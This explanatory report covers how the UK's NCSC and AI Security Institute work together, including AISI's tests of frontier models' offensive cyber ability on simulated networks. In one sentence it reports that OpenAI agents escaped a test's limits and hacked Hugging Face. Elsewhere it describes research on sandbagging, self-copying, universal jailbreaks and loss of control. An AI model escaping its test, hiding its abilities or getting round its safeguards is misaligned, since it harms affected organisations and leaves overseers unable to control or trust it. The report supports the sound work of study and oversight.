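# How the UK National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute work together

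## The two bodies and the change of name in February 2025

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) are British government bodies that both deal with how AI affects computer security. The NCSC is the national technical authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its researchers measure how far a model can get in breaking into a computer network, and the NCSC advises the people who defend networks against such attacks.

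### The National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC opened in October 2016, taking over work that had been shared by several offices, including CESG (GCHQ's information security arm) and CERT-UK, which coordinated the response to cyber incidents. George Osborne, then chancellor, had announced it in November 2015. It was meant to give companies one place to turn for advice and help. Its staff publish guidance, assess threats from hostile states and criminals, and help victims of serious attacks contain the damage.

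The NCSC is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, so its analysts can draw on secret information about attackers. The head of the NCSC reports to the director of GCHQ, who answers to the Foreign Secretary. The legal basis for the NCSC's advisory work is the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which gives GCHQ the task of advising on the protection of communications and information. The NCSC cannot fine a company or order it to fix a weakness. Sector regulators enforce the cyber security rules for essential services such as energy and water. GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 share one budget, the Single Intelligence Account, and its published accounts do not give separate figures for each agency.

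### The AI Security Institute

AISI is younger than the NCSC and has a weaker legal basis. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and in June it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The group was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, then became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, explains that it was needed because governments could make effective policy on AI only "if they understand the technology better than they do today".

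In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute described itself as having £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources and can mobilise more than £15 million in research grants. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says the Budget put another £500 million towards purposes that include AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of that money will reach the institute.

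Official pages differ on which ministry AISI belongs to. The institute developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026, soon after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the government announced that it would break up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, was still pressing ministers to confirm where DSIT's teams would go.

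AISI's website was not updated to reflect the July decision. In October 2026 its home page still described the institute as part of DSIT, as did the footer of the page on which its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 30 November. A prime minister's decision is stronger evidence than an old footer, so AISI is better described as part of the Cabinet Office, though the July announcement was in the future tense.

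The institute has no statute of its own, so Burnham could reassign it in a news release. It is a unit of a ministry, and ministers can enlarge, move or rename it as they like. Its accountability to Parliament is also unsettled. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

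### Who does what

AISI studies what models are able to do, and hacking is one ability among several. The AI Security Institute lists seven examples of its research areas:

- cyber misuse, or how much AI systems can help with attacks
- safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests
- alignment, or how reliably models behave as their makers intend
- control, or how people can oversee a model that is somewhat misaligned
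- autonomy, which includes a model's ability to do AI research or copy itself
- human influence
- the resilience of society as AI spreads

Of these risks, only cyber misuse falls clearly within the NCSC's field. AI is one of many sources of danger for the NCSC, whose staff deal with attacks whether or not the attacker used an AI model.

In the last days of November 2026, AISI and the NCSC each raised concerns about AI that reflected their different work. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the models themselves. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The NCSC warned that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. The Straits Times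 reported both in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The two bodies' responsibilities are not fully separate. Assessing whether a new model makes an attack on a power company more likely requires measuring the model and judging who would use it and against what defences. AISI is equipped to do the measurement, but the judgement requires the NCSC's knowledge of attackers and defences. The security of AI systems themselves could belong to either body, and the government addressed this subject in passing when it renamed AISI.

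### The announcement in Munich

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Days earlier Britain, like the United States, had declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Kyle's department issued a press release the same day as his announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 24 February he followed it with a letter to Onwurah's committee and a written statement to Parliament. The three texts overlap heavily, but their differences help to show how much of the change was real.

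The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team inside AISI, which would do research jointly with the Home Office. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, in support of a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for that purpose. The press release also announced that AISI would partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote in the letter that AISI's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl on assessing the dual-use (civilian and military) scientific capabilities of advanced AI, and that the institute would "continue" to work with partners across government. The present tense and the word "continue" suggest that at least part of what the press release presented as new was already happening.

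Each of the three texts mentions the NCSC once, in nearly the same words. AISI would work with the national security community, "including building on the expertise of" the NCSC, which the government called the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". The last two words leave the NCSC as the authority on securing AI systems, even though AISI now had both "AI" and "Security" in its name. None of the texts mentions a written agreement between the two bodies, a joint team or shared money, whereas the Home Office got a named team with a stated subject.

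In the letter, Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", an instruction that was not in the press release. He said in his parliamentary statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that US companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that Britain needed to scrutinise all models regardless of country of origin. The founding document had already included open-source systems in the institute's scope, so the emphasis on origin was newer.

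The government removed bias and free speech from AISI's work, stating in the press release that the institute "will not focus on" them. Kyle told Onwurah that his department dealt with these issues elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, the checking of AI systems before and during use. As he described them, neither programme involves testing frontier models for bias.

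### Whether it was a turn to security

Critics saw the new name as a retreat. In *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the journalist Mark Say quoted Michael Birtwhistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI. Birtwhistle accepted that national security was an essential duty and welcomed quick action on criminal misuse. But he objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope after promising to tackle such harms through it, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He added that questions remained about the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment.

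The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected for a different reason. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued that the partnership with Dstl showed the government turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She warned that scrutiny "under the banner of security" might be piecemeal or superficial and so pass models as fit for military use before they were ready. She wrote that frontier models have their own security weaknesses and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from industry partnerships.

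Khlaaf's reading of the Dstl partnership goes further than the government's texts, which describe assessing the risks of frontier AI and don't mention deploying it in the armed forces. Her point about independence is harder to dismiss. In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, an American AI company, on using its technology in public services. A different unit of the department had negotiated the agreement, but the government was now seeking commercial benefits from a company whose models its institute tests.

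Hogarth, still AISI's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle similarly told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had always had. The record supports them in part. Security in the ordinary sense was plainly in AISI's original remit, but so were several other subjects. According to the founding document of 2023, "Both AI safety and security are in scope". The original plan for evaluations had four headings: capabilities that malicious people could exploit (such as help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons), effects on society (including bias and discrimination), the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control.

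Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government has interpreted "AI safety" as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. By that definition, a terrorist's use of a chatbot was always a safety problem. "Security" usually suggests an adversary, so the word fits less well when a model goes wrong without anyone intending it.

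Yet AISI kept studying that kind of failure. The press release did not mention it, but in the letter Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves". In October 2025 Lloyd (2025), a minister in the Lords, listed the institute's subjects in *AI Security Institute* as cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems. Alignment, control and autonomy are three of the seven research areas on the 2026 list, and the directors' letter to Burnham was about losing control of AI.

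Those subjects did not shrink or disappear after the renaming, so it was not a thorough turn to security. Work on effects on society continued in a reduced form, as research on human influence and on resilience. Birtwhistle was right that the institute dropped bias. The institute also took on work on crime and became more closely associated in public with defence and intelligence. By the end of 2025 it had an interim director from GCHQ, Adam Beaumont.

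### Access by consent

AISI gained no new powers with its new name. It can test a model before release only if the developer provides it, an arrangement that dates back to voluntary commitments companies made at Bletchley Park in 2023. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was concerned by accounts that the institute had been unable to obtain some developers' models for pre-release testing. Access later improved, and by mid-2026 AISI was advertising pre-deployment access to leading models and "privileged access" to the way companies develop them.

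In September 2026 the arrangement failed when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had completed their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The episode showed that a request from Washington was enough to interrupt AISI's main line of work.

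Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire the institute, crediting it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with drawing technical talent into government on lower pay than industry offers. But they argue that an organisation with no legal power to compel access should not rely entirely on access. They want it also to help British firms become trusted testers of AI, and to deepen its research on problems such as how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. (An AI agent is a model that has tools and a goal and carries out many steps without further instruction.) The institute would still lack the power to compel access, but it would depend less on the laboratories' goodwill.

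In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the hack (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

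The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first conclusions on 18 November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work "invaluable" but lists three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The last is the most awkward for AISI, because its testers could have full access and conclude that a model is dangerous, and the company could still release it. The committee counted ten gaps in British arrangements. A statutory right of access to models would fill only one of them, and the others include the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a deployment.

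### Plans for a law

The idea of putting AISI into law predates its current name. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Kyle told technology executives after Labour took office in 2024 that a coming AI bill would make the institute an arm's-length body. Ministers then became vaguer. When an MP asked in March 2025 about regulatory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government had a clear ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. Asked in July whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment about the institute.

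That answer suits a hospital's diagnostic software or a bank's lending model, which already has a regulator. It doesn't suit AISI's work well, because the institute wants to examine a general-purpose model before anyone uses it for a particular purpose.

Narayan gave a different reason at the Labour conference in the autumn of 2026. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human ability. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, an AI lawyer at the firm CMS, who thought the minister was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil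 suit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban. Even if Narayan were right about the law, it would not help AISI, which has difficulty getting hold of models that companies train in other countries.

On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office said he had "asked" AI companies to be transparent and was offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He would also seek an international agreement in 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20, to let independent experts check how developers manage risk. The domestic law he promised was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens rules for essential services and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill strengthens the defences the NCSC advises on but does not improve AISI's access to models.

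Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was blunter on the BBC on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, arguing that development is concentrated in the United States and China and that a British law could restrict access to technology from abroad. Constantin (2026) used the headline *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

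Reynolds has a point about leverage, since the committee concedes that most developers of the most advanced models are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A company that disliked the tests could release its models in Britain late or never. But AISI lost its early access in September with no such law in force, so not legislating does not secure access either. The objection is also weaker against some of the committee's other concerns, such as whistleblower protection, which would not require a company to hand over an unreleased model. By convention the government replies to a select committee's report within two months, so its reply would be due in January 2027.

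## A GCHQ official at the head of the institute

Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director in September 2025 and returned to GCHQ in August 2026. His official biography lists no post at the NCSC, so the appointment linked AISI to GCHQ as a whole more than to its cyber security arm.

Senior people move between the two parts of GCHQ. Martin (2026), in *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*, reported that Chichester left the NCSC in December 2026 to become GCHQ's first "Tech Fellow", a technical adviser who works across the agency. He had helped to found the NCSC and was its director of operations. A tie to GCHQ's leadership is therefore likely to help AISI's dealings with the NCSC too, though this is an inference.

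### Beaumont's background and aims

AISI confirmed the appointment about a month after Beaumont started, in response to a question from a publication on AI policy. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, whom DSIT had promoted to interim director general for AI. The government's biography of Ilott, *Ollie Ilott*, lists AISI among his responsibilities in the new job, so the official above Beaumont was his predecessor, a DSIT civil servant.

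Beaumont had worked in government since 2007, and there was little about him online. His official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, credits him with leading an AI research laboratory, building partnerships with companies and handling crises during major terrorist incidents. He had also advised on security and defence policy in London and Washington. As chief AI officer he oversaw work on AI threats and on the adoption of AI "across the community", which presumably means the intelligence community. Most of the work was secret, so outsiders can check little of this.

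Beaumont told Transformer that he wanted to make AISI "a lasting authority on AI security" that would anticipate threats and help Britain and its partners for decades. In his statement, which did not mention the intelligence agencies, he stressed how little anyone knows about what AI will be like in 10, 20 or 30 years, and said the institute should "resist false certainty" and build up evidence the government could act on.

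In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that AISI had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit", which he connected with its change of name in February. By the end of the year, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, built a benchmark for early signs that a model could copy itself, and tried out ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. Beaumont wrote that AISI had also run several exercises and briefings with "national security partners" and other parts of government, to help officials plan for new AI capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis.

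The review is a poor guide to what Beaumont himself changed. He had been in the post for about four months, and much of what he described, including the narrower remit, had begun before he arrived.

### Defence or expertise

Journalists read the appointment as a sign that the government wanted AISI to focus on security. In *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, Hersey (2025) called it a further step towards security and defence and away from the institute's original priority, the safety of AI systems. He thought it matched changes at similar institutes abroad. Transformer wrote more cautiously that the appointment appeared to cement a focus on national security and would probably strengthen AISI's partnerships with the intelligence agencies.

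On a more favourable reading, Beaumont gave AISI expertise that it could not easily hire, and a way to learn things that GCHQ could not publish. AISI was two years old and had to judge how criminals and hostile states might use the models it tested. Beaumont had studied AI threats from inside an agency that watches both, and he knew how to handle classified material.

AISI did not obviously publish less on how models behave and how people can control them, although a fall would be expected if Hersey was right about the move away from safety. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its main publication of Beaumont's first months, covers areas "critical to national security and public safety" and reports that performance in some of them was doubling every eight months. But it also deals with safeguards. According to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI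 Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. This was about a 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system in some way.

That report drew on two years of tests, most of them from Ilott's time. The posts on AISI's blog in May and June 2026 are better evidence, because Beaumont had been in charge for at least eight months by then. AISI published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, a benchmark of whether they admit to being AI when a user asks, and a post on how fast AI is improving at cyber attacks. It also announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart and released some of its research software. Oversight and honesty are safety subjects,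 and a director who wanted a defence laboratory would have had little reason to put staff on them.

However, if AISI did more classified work for the intelligence agencies under Beaumont, its published work, including its blog, would be very unlikely to show it. There are public records of the exercises with national security partners, but not of what the exercises involved, and Beaumont did not name the partners. The first reading's prediction of a loss of safety research is therefore weak, and its prediction of closer work with the agencies is largely untestable.

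The favourable reading has a similar weakness. Beaumont's experience is documented, but no published evaluation is known to have relied on intelligence he brought with him. Cooperation did not depend on his presence either. In October 2026, two months after he left, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the NCSC and AISI were working on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents. When he left, AISI thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth" and strengthening its global standing, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, but this praise could apply to any successful administrator.

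### The leadership since August 2026

Henry de Zoete, who was not an intelligence official, took over in August 2026. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, gives his title as director, not chief executive. He had been Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, when he led the work that set up the institute and the Bletchley Park summit. He was also one of Britain's lead negotiators at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

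De Zoete's earlier career was in politics and business. According to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026), he was a special adviser to Michael Gove, then education secretary, from 2010 to 2013, and later digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. He also founded a company that helped households with their bills. In March 2026 a Labour government made him a part-time adviser on AI and investment at DSIT, before he moved to AISI.

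Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He had been at the institute from the beginning, although UKTN presented him as a new arrival from DSIT. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce that became AISI, and most recently led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams as a deputy director. His promotion is a further reason to doubt that Beaumont turned AISI away from safety in his year as its head.

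Jade Leung was AISI's chief technology officer and, from August 2025, also the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay at AISI as vice-chair and become security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a unit at the centre of government that coordinates its AI work. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

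Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ilott leads that taskforce. AISI's first director and its former chief technology officer therefore both work close to the prime minister, and the institute's current head advised Sunak on creating it. These personal ties to Downing Street are more numerous and better documented than any to GCHQ.

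### The letter to Burnham

Three months after taking over, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter dated 29 November 2026. Its cyber evidence concerns the length of tasks AI can complete without help. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI had found this length was doubling every eight months. By February, newer models had brought the doubling time below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

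Burnham read two passages about the loss of control, the letter's main subject, to the Liaison Committee, the group of committee chairs who question the prime minister. The MP Liam Byrne published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). In the transcript's first passage from the letter, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement. The Straits Times attributed to the letter the remark that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript Burnham says this himself after the quotation ends.

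A figure from the NCSC needs the same care. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. News reports presented this alongside AISI's findings, but Burnham cited it separately, in connection with the recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He did not give the number of attacks or explain what counted as AI-assisted. The figure might reflect more attacks, better detection or a greater willingness to report them.

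### Other links between staff

GCHQ was involved with AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, long before Beaumont arrived. In September 2023 the Taskforce announced an advisory board that included GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler, two other senior national security officials, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. That membership is hard to reconcile with Hersey's contrast between an original concern with safety and a later turn to security. The institute's founding document also gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and intelligence would clearly be useful for that work.

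Beaumont's year at AISI looks like a secondment, a fixed-term loan of an employee to another organisation. He held the post on an interim basis and, in UKTN's words, returned to "a previous position" at GCHQ. But neither his biography nor AISI's message of thanks describes the year as a secondment, and the terms are not public.

In its job advertisements, AISI has typically required the government's baseline check, which covers identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. It has also strongly preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorist check, and asked for higher clearance only for some posts. GCHQ normally puts its staff, including those of the NCSC, through developed vetting, the level required for regular access to top secret material. Most AISI researchers therefore probably cannot read the NCSC's most sensitive assessments. A director who can read them,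 and who knows what to ask for, would matter more there than in an organisation where everybody has clearance.

Staff of the two bodies have also published work on cyber security together. NCSC specialists often sign with a first name and an initial, so it is hard for outsiders to tell when someone has moved from one body to the other.

### What the public can find out

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 treats the two bodies very differently. AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can ask for its records, and officials must normally answer within 20 working days. They can refuse if disclosure would harm national security, policymaking or the commercial interests of a company whose model AISI tested, but for each of these grounds they must weigh the public interest in releasing the information. Material that a developer gave in confidence has stronger protection. A requester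 who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

The NCSC does not have to answer such requests, because the act's definition of a government department excludes GCHQ, which the NCSC is part of.

The secrecy also covers some of AISI's files, because section 23 of the act exempts any information that a public body received from GCHQ, directly or indirectly, or that relates to GCHQ. This exemption is absolute, so officials need not consider the public interest. They can often decline even to confirm that a document exists. A minister can sign a certificate that the exemption applies, which is conclusive unless a tribunal overturns it on appeal.

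A memo in which Beaumont set AISI's research priorities would fall under the ordinary rules, even though he came from GCHQ. A threat assessment that GCHQ sent him would be exempt, and officials could probably also withhold the terms on which GCHQ released him. Sending AISI's own test results to the NCSC does not make them exempt, but the NCSC's reply is exempt. As the two bodies work together more, the ​share of AISI's records that the public has no right to see grows.

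The same difference applies to the warnings of late November. Anyone can read the directors' argument, because Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter the day after it was dated. A researcher could not use the act to make the NCSC release the numbers behind his statement on AI-assisted attacks, and section 23 would also cover any copy held by the Cabinet Office.

Parliament has more access than the public. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, oversees GCHQ. It takes most of its evidence in private, and the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from its reports before publication. Heads of the NCSC have also answered questions in public before other committees. AISI answers to ordinary select committees, which publish most of their evidence but cannot routinely see secret material. Only the Intelligence and Security Committee could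 therefore find out what AISI and GCHQ did together in Beaumont's year.

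## Testing how well AI models can attack a network

Most of the public joint work by AISI and the NCSC concerns how well AI models can break into computer networks. AISI measures this on simulated networks, and the NCSC uses the results in its advice to organisations that run real ones. The NCSC also sees real attacks as they happen, and in 2026 these were much less sophisticated than the attacks the best models could carry out in AISI's tests.

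### How AISI scores a model

The AI Security Institute runs two types of cyber test. Narrow tasks check specific skills at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, check whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack from start to finish.

In a range test, researchers give the model a goal, a computer with hacking tools and a limited number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model then works without help. If the researchers have divided the attack into steps, they record how many the model completed and whether it reached the end. They repeat the test because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time.

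The number of attempts is usually small, so the success rates are rough. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known early range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended company network. Its designers deliberately left a route for the attacker to find. AISI credits the American security company SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges for this research, in a testimonial on the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI* page.

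AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 steps on a budget of 10 million tokens but did not finish the range. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, had averaged 1.7 steps. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so an attacker could get further just by spending more on tokens.

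In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 or 3 of 10 attempts, but the difference means little with so few attempts.

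### Zero Energy

AISI's researchers then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026. It had paused testing earlier that year after an incident in August.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the set-up. The network had three separate sections, for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own Active Directory, the Microsoft software that controls accounts and permissions. Its defences included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for malicious activity, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model started on a machine with hacking tools and a network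 connection but no login details. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the research section's main administrator account. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.)

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
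| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily let AISI try GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and that AISI's staff ran the tests over four days starting on 10 November. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would need.

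The models' methods struck AISI's researchers most. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber security, the top level of the company's risk framework. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

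### How far the result reaches

A mistake in the range's router gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI compares this to an attacker who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence that the models can take over a network from a foothold, but weaker evidence that they can gain one. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

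The network also had no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond, although automated protection was running. A 15-hour run would give a team a lot of time to notice, so the results cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection or caused lasting harm on a live network.

The network itself also had limitations. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. That may have helped models whose goal was to obtain a password hash. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which gave models fewer ways in but also less to search.

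Some of the limits may have led AISI to underestimate the models. According to Zorz, larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". But 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

### The NCSC's role in Zero Energy

The NCSC reviewed the range's design but does not appear to have co-designed it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes building the series of harder ranges "in consultation with" the NCSC. The news site KBY Technologies wrote that Zero Energy "was designed with the NCSC". But Zorz and Constantin, who both drew on AISI's technical report, describe the NCSC as a reviewer and SpecterOps as the company that helped build the range. The abstract of that report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6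 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, calls the network "security design reviewed" without naming the reviewer.

The review makes the result more credible because the NCSC's specialists know what a well-defended network looks like and could notice if AISI's staff had built one that was easier to attack than they realised. The review could not rule out construction errors, such as the router fault.

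### From results to public advice

In spring 2026 AISI and the NCSC jointly wrote a post on how defenders could use advanced AI. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents it as a counterpart to AISI's research on attacks and lists three uses: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The post was optimistic and described how organisations could prepare now to "retain a defender advantage" as AI improved.

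In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones. In an open letter that month, the government asked business leaders to prepare for attacks that use AI and directed them to existing NCSC guidance.

By September an NCSC official was less hopeful about defence. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. He started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. An attacker can run an AI agent on someone else's network and accept whatever it breaks, but a company that does the same on its own network has to answer to its customers and staff. Chismon's argument gives a reason to doubt that defenders would keep their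 advantage, though it does not quite contradict the spring post, which was about what they could achieve if they prepared.

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy with Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It appeared on the day AISI published the results, so NCSC staff had presumably seen them beforehand. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Haigh called the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against reading them as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

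Haigh also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, a conclusion that could not be drawn from AISI's test. He thought this especially true of networks that did not meet Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic protections, or the NCSC's more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

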